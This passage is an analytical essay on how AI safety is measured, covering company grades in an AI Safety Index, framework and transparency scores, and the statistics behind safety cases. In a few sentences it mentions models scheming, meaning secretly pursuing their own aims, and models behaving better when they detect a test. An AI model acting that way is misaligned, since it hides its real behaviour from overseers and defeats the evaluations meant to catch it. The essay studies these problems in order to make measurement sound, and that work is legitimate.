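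Thresholds written in words have the same problem. OpenAI's 2025 framework puts a model at the High level for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. That is closer to what people worry about than a number of hours, but two assessors could easily disagree about whether a model qualifies, and nobody can calculate how often they would. METR's time horizon seems less reliable than this threshold partly because METR published enough data for others to find the horizon's faults.

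A numerical threshold is therefore probably best used as Anthropic used its checkpoint in 2024, to decide when a closer examination must begin. An error in the number then leads to some extra testing or a delay, but does not determine the safeguards by itself. The threshold would still need frequent revision. If horizons double every four months, those of the best models grow from one hour to eight in a year, so a threshold that seemed remote when a regulator proposed it could be out of date by the time it took effect.

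## Letter grades for companies' safety practices

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) gives letter grades to nine AI companies, none higher than a C+. The institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, describes the index as an assessment of how responsibly companies develop and deploy advanced AI. That covers much more than whether a model refuses a request or how long a task it can complete.

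The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey of the companies. They sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | Example | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Outside testing before release | C+ |
| Current Harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks | B- |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies risks | B- |
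| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people | D+ |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Protection for whistleblowers | B |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Publishing the instructions given to a chatbot | B+ |

Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford. Each reviewer read the evidence for the domains they knew about and gave every company a letter grade in each, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores with equal weights.

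### How the grades add up

An A is worth 4.0 points, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. The table compares the published results with two recalculations, one that rounds each score to the nearest letter and one that averages the six domain letters.

| Company | Score | Published grade | Nearest grade | Average of domain letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
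| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | 2.55 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | 1.95 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | 1.05 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | 0.57 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D | 0.68 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | 0.23 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | 0.12 |

The institute evidently rounds down. It gives Anthropic's 2.66 a C+ (2.3), though the score is much closer to a B- (2.7), and it fails xAI with 0.65 because a D- starts at 0.7. Rounding down is legitimate, but two of the report's main findings depend on it. If the institute rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have a B-, and only Mistral would fail, instead of one company each from the United States, China and Europe. The institute also rounds inconsistently, since OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

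Alibaba Cloud ranks ahead of Z.ai on the domain letters but behind it in the published order. The published order may still be right, because an F covers every domain score below 0.7, and Z.ai has three Fs to Alibaba Cloud's two, so the letters may leave out more of its points. But Z.ai's published lead of 0.01 is too small to be meaningful. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised Alibaba Cloud's grade by one step, such as from D to D+, its domain score would rise by 0.06 and its overall score by 0.01, which would tie the two companies.

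The order of the top four is much more secure. It stays the same if any one of the six domains is left out and the letters for the other five are averaged. Lower down, the only domain that makes much difference is Current Harms, where xAI got an F and both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a C-. Without it, xAI rises from seventh to fifth. The hidden decimals make that reversal uncertain, but the three companies would at least be close.

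Changes over time are harder to interpret than the ranking. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), used evidence up to 8 November 2025. OpenAI has since fallen from a C+ to a C, missing a C+ by only 0.02. Between the two editions, the institute added two indicators to Current Harms and one new reviewer joined the panel, and either change could easily move a score by 0.02.

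### The case for expert judgement

The institute let its reviewers choose the weights so that they could emphasise what they considered most critical. A fixed formula would have handled some of the evidence badly. For example, Meta's whistleblowing policy looks reasonable on paper, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other cases, which a checklist limited to the policy would have missed.

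Reviewers can agree on every fact and still give very different grades because they weigh the facts differently. Suppose a company deserves a B (3 points) for its benchmark results and an F (0 points) for its record of incidents. A reviewer who gives the benchmarks three-quarters of the weight gives the company 2.25, a C. One who gives them a quarter gives it 0.75, a D-. The institute supplies grading scales to keep reviewers consistent, but each grade on a scale combines several judgements. For Current Harms, a C means occasional moderate failures, reasonable robustness and serious harms that are mostly under control. A company could easily meet one of those conditions and not the others.

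Reviewers don't always apply the same considerations to every company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta dropped earlier bans on military uses of their models, and xAI and Mistral seek defence work. But according to the Future of Life Institute, the reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic. Their comments on Existential Safety also include contested technical opinions. One reviewer argued at length that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". That may be right, but many safety researchers would disagree, and a panel with more of them might have graded Anthropic higher.

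The size of these effects is unknown because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. Confidentiality presumably helps reviewers be candid about powerful companies. But the institute could publish the spread of grades in each domain without naming reviewers, so readers would know whether most reviewers gave a company about a D+ or whether the D+ averaged Bs and Fs.

### Whether the grades measure safety or disclosure

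The five companies that answered the institute's survey all rank above the four that didn't. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of this split would be 1 in 126.

A company that takes safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it, in which case the pattern is no cause for concern. But the answers also give reviewers evidence they can't get elsewhere. Sixteen of the questions are about whistleblowing, and Google DeepMind and Meta have not published whistleblowing policies, so the survey gave them a way to get credit for their internal practices. A company with the same practices would have looked worse if it had ignored the survey.

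Answering is also one of the ten indicators under Information Sharing. If a reviewer weighted those ten equally, the difference between an A and an F for answering would be worth 4.0 ÷ 10 ÷ 6, or about 0.07 points overall. That would be enough to put Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai or to raise xAI from an F to a D-, but it is far too small to explain the gap of more than a point between Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud.

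xAI provides a rough before-and-after comparison. It failed to submit a response for the first time since the first edition, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. However, reviewers had other reasons to mark it down, including reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual images of minors on a large scale. Z.ai is a useful counterexample, since it answered the survey and still got an F for governance.

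Another Information Sharing indicator is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 superintelligence statement, which the institute organised. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. A company might decline to sign because it is reckless or because it thinks such a ban would be unenforceable. The indicator measures agreement with the institute's policy position, and someone who doesn't share that position has no reason to count such agreement as part of safety. The developers of a formative index may define responsible conduct however they like, but readers can't tell from the name "AI Safety Index" that this definition includes agreement with the institute's policy position.

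Four of the nine Current Harms indicators are benchmarks. One is HELM Safety, so its saturated tests and partial dependence on reasoning ability also affect the grades. The institute says that benchmark results are a floor and that the domain probably understates real harm. The indicator for major incidents partly reflects popularity, because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will be involved in more tragedies than an equally careless one that few people use.

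A larger difficulty is that the institute relies mainly on public information and can't verify what companies claim. It says that because companies control what they disclose, it is difficult "to distinguish between poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation". In effect, it concedes that the index may partly measure how much companies disclose rather than how safe their practices are.

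Real incidents do little to separate the two. The institute stopped collecting evidence weeks before companies disclosed the break-ins of summer 2026. Those break-ins involved models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two highest-ranked companies, but companies that search harder find more incidents, so this doesn't show that the ranking is reversed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) sensibly warns buyers that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs.

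### SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks

One way to check the grades is to compare them with another organisation's. SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, has rated AI companies since 2024. Its first system, which *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes, scored companies out of five and counted anything above four as strong, but no company came close to four.

SaferAI's researchers now use percentages and a narrower scope. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025, using 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion, depending on how fully it covers it. A firm promise earns more than a phrase like "we may consider". The criteria are grouped into four dimensions,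 which count equally, and the researchers weighted the criteria within each dimension by importance.

Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The standard is deliberately demanding, but a company that copied the best provision any competitor had written for each criterion would score 54%.

Stelling and colleagues made their scores much easier to check than the Future of Life Institute's grades. They published a quotation and an explanation for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, so a company that disagrees can point to the exact passage. They also disclosed that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. That is an obvious conflict of interest, though G42's score doesn't affect the comparison with the Future of Life Institute's grades, because the institute didn't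 grade G42.

Earlier scores give some idea of how stable the method is. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute posted scores for five companies, using SaferAI's structure. Its *Risk Governance* (2025) gave Anthropic 48% and Meta 15%, almost the same as the 49% and 15% that Stelling and colleagues reported in December. Scores for risk identification changed more. *Risk Identification* (2025) put Meta first with 33% and xAI last with 5%, but by December Meta had 23% and xAI 22%. xAI published a new framework in August, which probably explains its rise.

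The December study ranks companies in nearly the same order as the AI Safety Index. Among the five companies that appear in both and have published frameworks, the only difference is that the study places Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%). Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework sets out specific threat scenarios, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, considered a wider range of evidence and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

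The index and SaferAI's ratings aren't independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. The Future of Life Institute took the indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI, which also supplied the evidence behind its own ratings. The institute's reviewers assigned their own grades, and some companies had rewritten their frameworks by then. But if SaferAI's criteria leave out something important, both sets of scores will probably miss it.

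The two sets of ratings match less closely on the distances between companies than on their order. OpenAI is 13 percentage points ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's scores, but only one step ahead, C+ to C, in the institute's grades for frameworks. Anthropic's B- from the institute sounds far better than its 34% from SaferAI. Neither scale has a natural unit, so a reader can't tell how much better one company's practices are than another's.

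Both methods also depend on what companies write down. Stelling and colleagues say they assess whether a commitment exists, not whether it is good or whether the company keeps it. They give the example of xAI, whose framework promised to share evaluation results but which released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing the model and its test results.

### A narrower index of transparency

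The Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids part of this problem by measuring only disclosure. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) introduced it as a score for how openly companies describe the large models they build, and the project has since published two more editions. A company gets one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies. The indicators cover what went into the model (such as data and computing power), the model itself, and how people use it.

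Checking whether a company discloses its training compute comes close to measuring disclosure directly, because one can look for the figure. Judging whether the same company has a credible plan for controlling superintelligence requires far more interpretation.

For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), two researchers independently scored 13 companies on every indicator and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. If each awarded points about 40% of the time, chance would produce 52% agreement, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.78. That is good reliability, and the Future of Life Institute has published nothing comparable.

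A company gets a point on one indicator for disclosing how it pays the people who produce its training data, where they live and what protections they have. It would get the point even if it disclosed very low pay, whereas a company that paid generously and disclosed nothing would not. This is correct for an index of transparency, but it means that IBM's 95 out of 100, the highest score so far, is little evidence that IBM's models are safe.

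Some companies object to the index itself. Of the 23 that Wan and colleagues contacted, one said it was too busy to prepare a report and another said this type of transparency isn't appropriate for companies that sell to businesses. The three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses, which is a good answer to the second objection. A more serious worry is that describing security measures helps attackers. Wan and colleagues reply that their indicator on preventing model theft requires too little detail to do much damage. Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information, both disclosed enough to score the point for that indicator.

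A company's effort also affects its score. Across the 15 main topics that Wan and colleagues chart, the seven companies that wrote their own reports average about 55%, and the six whose reports the researchers compiled average about 28%. Companies could also respond to their draft scores, which raised the average by nearly ten points. Some of that increase came from new disclosures, and some came from existing documents the researchers had missed. A company that doesn't take part will therefore probably look less transparent than it is.

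The averages over time need similar caution:

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Main change in method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers searched for public information |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Companies submitted reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | New indicators, some of them stricter |

The fall in 2025, which Wan and colleagues interpret as a loss of transparency, may partly reflect changes to the indicators. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same and 55 were completely new, so a company that disclosed exactly as much as before could have lost points. Some of the decline is clearly real, since AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 and stopped in 2025. The researchers could estimate how much of the decline is real by comparing the same companies on the nine unchanged indicators, although nine would be a small sample.

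The transparency index measures little besides disclosure, so it can also be used to test the AI Safety Index. If the safety grades measure more than disclosure, they should agree more closely with another assessment of safety practices than with the transparency index.

| Company | AI Safety Index, 2026 | SaferAI's framework score, 2025 | Transparency rank among these five, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
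| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 2 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 4 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 5 |

The safety grades agree equally well with both. In each case the rankings differ only by a swap of two adjacent companies, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9. With only five companies, one in 24 random orderings would agree at least that closely, so neither figure is precise. Careful companies may also be open ones, and the transparency index includes some questions about risk. Still, this comparison provides no evidence that the safety grades measure anything beyond a company's willingness to publish.

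DeepSeek is the best evidence that transparency and safety differ. It falls in the middle group for transparency, near OpenAI and Meta, partly because it releases its models' weights and describes how they work. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave it an F because it has no published safety framework and offers little evidence of testing for dangerous capabilities.

### Unknown is not the same as no

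An evaluator who finds no evidence that a company does something has to decide how to score the company. The Future of Life Institute leaves this decision to its reviewers, who disagree. Some found "not much to evaluate" in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which all got an F, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers.

Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters: The AI Pluralism Index* (2026) handles missing evidence more explicitly, by giving each indicator either a score between 0 and 1 or the label "unknown". The index is meant to measure how much the people affected by AI can shape its goals, data, safeguards and use. Its four equally weighted parts are participation, inclusion, transparency and accountability.

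Mushkani calculates the result in three ways. The "known-only" score averages the indicators with evidence. The "evidence" score counts every unknown as zero, and an optimistic version counts every unknown as 1. The index also reports coverage, the share of indicators with any evidence.

In the pilot, OpenAI had a known-only score of 0.32 with about 40% coverage, and Anthropic had 0.20 with about 28%. If coverage is similar across the four parts, the other two scores can be calculated from these figures. For OpenAI, the evidence score is 0.32 × 0.40 = 0.13, and the optimistic score adds the 60% of indicators that are unknown.

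| | Known-only | Unknowns count as 0 | Unknowns count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.78 |

OpenAI leads on the first two scores, but the ranges overlap almost completely, and Anthropic could be ahead if its undocumented practices are good. The extremes of these ranges are unlikely, as they were when Gerchick and colleagues calculated similar limits for applicants of unknown race. But a reader who saw only 0.32 and 0.20 would be far too confident about how the companies rank.

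The choice of score also affects companies' incentives. A company can raise its known-only score by hiding its weak points, because an indicator without evidence drops out of the average. Counting unknowns as zero removes that incentive, which is why Mushkani recommends it to anyone buying AI or using it where safety is critical. It also penalises a company that does good work but doesn't publish it. This seems the better error for a safety index, since the company can correct it by publishing, though readers should then read a low score as "not demonstrated".

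The scoring guide doesn't perfectly separate "no" from "unknown". For indicators that allow partial credit, it gives a zero when there is no verifiable document, which is hard to distinguish from having no evidence.

Mushkani also specifies in advance what a valid index should show. Its transparency scores should correlate with other transparency indices without matching them completely, and its inclusion scores should follow independent measures of language coverage and accessibility. Cronbach and Meehl wanted predictions like these, which could prove wrong. The pilot results list scores and coverage but no correlations, so they don't yet test the predictions. The Future of Life Institute could adopt the same plan with little effort.

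### Whether companies respond to grades

Supporters of public grades hope that companies will improve to protect their reputations. Companies have responded most clearly to the transparency index. For the 2024 edition, 14 companies submitted reports, and on average they published new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) suggests that the index and other pressures contributed to these disclosures. But only seven companies submitted reports in 2025, and Meta's score halved.

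Publishing a document makes a company more transparent, which is what a transparency index measures, but a safety index can treat it only as evidence of safer practices, and a company can publish without changing its practices. For example, 11 of the 16 companies that had promised the White House to protect their models from theft had published nothing about that protection by the end of 2024. In the 2025 transparency index, eight of 13 companies disclosed their measures, some of them because the researchers had asked. The public now knows more, but nothing indicates that the models became harder to steal.

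Companies' safety frameworks have become fuller, but some of the promises in them have become weaker. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so the law is at least as likely as the grades to have prompted the changes. Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems approached dangerous thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Several now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

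Anthropic still received the highest grade for its framework. One reviewer said that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but reviewers also found its framework the most detailed. Both judgements seem fair, and a single letter can't convey both. Separate grades for how clear a company's commitments are and how much they require would show when commitments become clearer but less demanding.

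Legal penalties may even discourage companies from making specific promises. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Vaguer promises are harder to violate, so a cautious lawyer might recommend them. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 omitted them. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. They don't establish why xAI removed the thresholds, and California had not yet passed its law at the time.

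Nobody has shown that a grade made a company's models safer. A partial test would be to keep some indicators secret until after grading. If companies improved on the published indicators but not on similar secret ones, they would be tailoring their practices to the published indicators. Evaluators could also score kept promises separately from new ones. Anyone can check the public record to see whether xAI released the evaluation results it had promised, and this is better evidence of its conduct than the promise was.

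## Probabilities and indicators in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It addresses whether a particular model is safe enough to release, which a regulator can't determine from a grade for a whole company. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and carmakers, healthcare providers and others have since adopted them.

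A safety case is mostly words, but it can include three kinds of numbers: a target for acceptable risk, the developer's confidence in each claim, and indicators that the developer monitors after release.

### An argument that a model can't help hackers

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show in *Safety case template for frontier AI* how a developer could argue that a model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. This "inability argument" holds that the model couldn't cause serious harm even without safeguards. The template combines claims about the world, evidence that is mostly test results, and arguments for why each claim follows from the one below it.

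| Level | Claim | Why it should support the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | Releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | |
| Type of attack | The model wouldn't help attackers with known kinds of attack | A separate branch of the case covers new kinds |
| Scenario | It can't raise a technical non-expert to a cybersecurity apprentice's level at attacking critical infrastructure | A model that fails at the easiest harmful tasks is unlikely to manage harder ones |
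| Proxy task | It can't reach that level on puzzles about finding and exploiting flaws | The puzzles require the skills that real attacks require |
| Test result | It scored no higher than an apprentice in one set of tests | The testers got the model to do its best |

In these puzzles, known as capture-the-flag challenges, the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. Anyone with the test records can check the bottom claim, but every step above it needs an assumption. A safety case is therefore similar to Michael Kane's approach to test scores, in which he recommended writing out each inference and looking for the weakest.

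Goemans and colleagues also list reasons the argument might fail, which safety engineers call defeaters. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure might choose puzzles that the model is bad at.

The branch on new kinds of attack is much weaker. Nobody can test a model on attacks that nobody has thought of, so the developer provides evidence that it will watch for them, revise the safety case and take the model offline if necessary. Feakins and colleagues object that the template gives no argument connecting this evidence to the claim that the model "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks". It is hard to see how any argument could connect them, because a plan for responding to an attack doesn't make the attack impossible.

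An inability argument also fails once the model has the ability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument, in which the developer shows that a model stays below a series of capability "red lines". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. A safety case for Astra would have to argue that the safeguards hold, which is harder to establish than a model's failure on a puzzle.

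### How many clean tests a target requires

Goemans and colleagues chose not to set a numerical target for acceptable risk. They thought that nobody could reliably tell whether an AI model met one, and that linking test scores to a precise figure would suggest more rigour than the field has.

Engineers in some other industries do work to numerical targets, such as safety integrity levels, which limit how often a safety system may fail dangerously. Feakins and colleagues see a possible equivalent in Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, but the resemblance is loose, since Anthropic's levels depend on what a model can do, not on how often its safeguards fail. British safety law also relies on a principle that needs no fixed number. Whoever is responsible for a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

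A numerical target is only useful if a developer can show that it has met it, and for rare failures this takes an enormous amount of testing. If a model fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

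For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is where the 3/n rule in earlier sections comes from. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million trials, a developer needs about three million trials without a single failure. Any failures raise the requirement:

| Failures observed | Upper limit on the failure rate | Trials needed for one in a million |
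|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |

A developer that finds a failure usually wants to fix it, but the fix changes the model. Strictly speaking, the count then restarts from zero.

One failure per million conversations may also be a weak target. A service with 100 million conversations a day could meet it and still have 100 failures daily. That might be acceptable if the failures were rude replies, but not if they were working instructions for a nerve agent.

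The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above 3/n, n tests would all pass less than 5% of the time. The probability that the model meets the target need not be 95%, because it also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

The trials must be independent, but in tests of language models they often aren't. Suppose a developer sends 1,000 prompts 3,000 times each and sees no failures. If the model always responds to a given prompt in the same way, the developer has effectively run only 1,000 trials, and the upper limit is 0.3% instead of one in a million.

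The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind the developer never tested, and the model fails on half of them. The real failure rate is then at least 0.5%, or 5,000 times the target, and running more of the same tests won't reveal it. Persistent attackers, or a model that behaves better when it detects a test, can widen the gap between the tested and real rates further.

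Feakins and colleagues mention a training method that OpenAI and Apollo Research said could cut the risk of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that the developer might accept the rest as residual risk, the risk left after every precaution. But a rate measured in tests does not establish the risk in use, and a developer that treats the two as the same may accept a larger risk than it realises.

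### From a benchmark score to a risk

Safety engineers define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that few measure either. For 79% of them, the main or only result was a pass-or-fail rate. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. 81% tested only for known risks, and 68% used isolated exchanges of one prompt and one reply.

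As a first step towards measuring risk, Yu and colleagues propose weighting each failure rate by how often people make that kind of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They illustrate the formula with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalences from WildChat, the public collection of chats. However, two rows of the table in their main text are inconsistent. Violence has a refusal rate of 80.6% and a prevalence of 0.79%, which should produce about 153 unrefused requests per 100,000 queries, but the table lists 1,150. For sexual content, the figures should produce about 901, but the table lists 120.

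The paper's appendix shows what went wrong. It has the same prevalences, but the refusal rates for violence and sexual content are the other way round, and so are the results. With the appendix's figures, the formula works:

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of queries | Unrefused requests per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
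| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The main text therefore names violence as the category with very high exposure, when it should name sexual content. The general point still holds after this correction, because the refusal rates differ by less than 20 percentage points while the estimated frequencies differ by a factor of about 1,000.

The formula assumes that the benchmark's requests resemble the ones people make, and that every reply other than a refusal is a failure. Its prevalences may also be wrong for other services. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat's users are not a representative sample, and say they want to show how much prevalence matters, not to estimate risk precisely.

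The most important omission is severity. By the corrected table, Claude 3 Haiku would respond to about 1,000 requests for sexual content for every self-harm request it failed to refuse. If the average self-harm failure does more than about 1,000 times as much damage as the average sexual content failure, self-harm is the greater risk, even though it is at the bottom of the table. Such a difference is plausible, since most sexual content requested from a chatbot is presumably fiction.

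Combining a failure's probability with its severity requires more than a severity score from 1 to 5. Perrier (2025) notes in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that quantitative risk analysis only works with variables whose type of scale is known. Suppose one failure has a probability of 1% and a severity of 5, and another has a probability of 3% and a severity of 2. Multiplying probability by severity gives 0.05 and 0.06, so the second looks worse. But if level 5 means a thousand deaths and level 2 means a minor injury, the first is worse. The levels only rank harms, and multiplying them treats the distances between ranks as real quantities.

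Money avoids this problem, because its scale has a unit. Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright failures might cost a service that receives 3.65 million queries a year:

1. About 1% of queries are attempted jailbreaks, or 36,500 a year.
2. GPT-4 Turbo fails on 0.6% of jailbreaks that ask for copyrighted text, which gives 219 failures.
3. About 0.2% of alleged infringements lead to a lawsuit, which gives 0.44 lawsuits.
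4. A typical award is $31,591, so the expected cost is about $14,000 a year.

Yu and colleagues round this to $10,000 and present it as an order of magnitude. In step 2, they treat every jailbreak as a request for copyrighted text because they had no figure for the real share. The $31,591 in step 4 is an average on a logarithmic scale, which limits the influence of very large awards, but an expected cost should give those awards their full weight. If awards follow a lognormal distribution with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the ordinary average is about 13 times as high, which raises the expected cost to about $180,000. This kind of error would matter even more for catastrophic risks, where nearly all the expected harm comes from rare extreme cases.

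Even a good estimate of a model's total harm doesn't measure how safe the model is. Yu and colleagues estimate the potential harm from poor replies to American teenagers about suicide attempts. Their figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 14 times that for Claude Sonnet 5, but GPT-5.6 Sol also has about 20 times as many of these conversations, so Claude Sonnet 5's estimated harm per conversation is about one and a half times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A public health official might reasonably start with GPT-5.6 Sol because it reaches more teenagers, while a parent choosing between the two would want the figure per conversation.

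### Confidence in each claim

A safety case can need both a target for how often a system fails and a level of confidence that its argument is right. For example, a developer might be 90% confident that a model's failure rate is below one in a million.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate confidence for a small part of the cyber argument by Goemans and colleagues. The claim is that the developer can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. It has three parts, to which Barrett and colleagues gave invented probabilities:

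- Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day (0.6).
- The developer updates the safety case within another five days (0.9).
- The developer takes the model offline within one more day (0.8).

The argument also needs four assumptions, including that there is no delay between the steps and that an emergency drill resembles a real emergency. That makes seven components, all of which must hold.

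One method multiplies the seven probabilities. The product of the three above is 0.43, and doubts about the four assumptions reduce it to about 0.2. A more pessimistic method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1. Here the doubts total more than 1, so the confidence is zero.

To be 95% confident in the seven-day claim, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993^7 ≈ 0.95. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such high confidence, especially in predictions about how executives will behave in a crisis. A full safety case is also much larger, and with 100 components at 99.3% each, the product is about 50%.

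These products can be misleading for several reasons. Multiplication assumes that the doubts are independent, but one underfunded team might be responsible for monitoring, revisions and shutdown. If it is overwhelmed, all three could fail together. The result for three claims at 90% depends on how the doubts are related:

| Relationship between the doubts | Chance that all three claims are true |
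|---|---|
| No two can be true together | 70% |
| Independent | 73% |
| All true or all false together | 90% |

Adding up the doubts always gives the result in the first row. This is a lower limit on confidence however the doubts are related, so the method is the safer choice when nobody knows how they are related. Barrett and colleagues are wrong to say that this method also assumes independence.

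Multiplication also penalises thoroughness. If a developer finds a hidden assumption and adds it to the case with 98% confidence that it holds, the score falls, even though the case is now more complete. If a regulator set a minimum score, developers would have a reason to leave assumptions out. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed the method that Barrett and colleagues used, allow assessors to raise the result for a careful argument. But this adjustment is subjective, so the final number partly reflects the assessor's opinion of the case.

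Multiplying probabilities is also the wrong calculation when two arguments separately support the same claim. If each has a 90% chance of being sound and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that at least one is sound is 99%. But the flaws may well be related. For example, two sets of tests by different teams don't provide independent support if the model detects that both are tests.

Finally, a low confidence result, such as 0.2, means that the argument gives poor support to the seven-day claim. It doesn't mean that danger is highly probable, because the developer might still shut the model down in time, or no new kind of attack might appear.

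### Where the probabilities come from

The developer has an interest in high numbers, so Barrett and colleagues looked for a more reproducible source for the estimates. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make forecasts, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. They used 50 copies of one language model, GPT-4o mini, as the experts and instructed them to play roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies had up to five rounds to reach a consensus.

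Barrett and colleagues first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. By their measure, its probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's human forecasters. They then asked it how likely each of eight defeaters in the template was to hold. When they repeated the exercise ten times, the estimates for each defeater varied little, with standard deviations of four to seven percentage points.

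This shows that the method is fairly reliable, but it is little evidence that the answers are right. Fifty copies of one model share blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people would be. The panel also put seven of the eight defeaters between 62% and 73%, although they ranged from secret attacks to biased evaluators. Either these defeaters are about equally likely, or the panel gives similar answers for any defeater that sounds plausible. Including some defeaters that experts had already confirmed or ruled out would have helped to show which explanation is right.

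The final estimate also gives more weight to copies whose answers change least between rounds, even when good objections should have changed those answers.

### Whether to put a number on confidence

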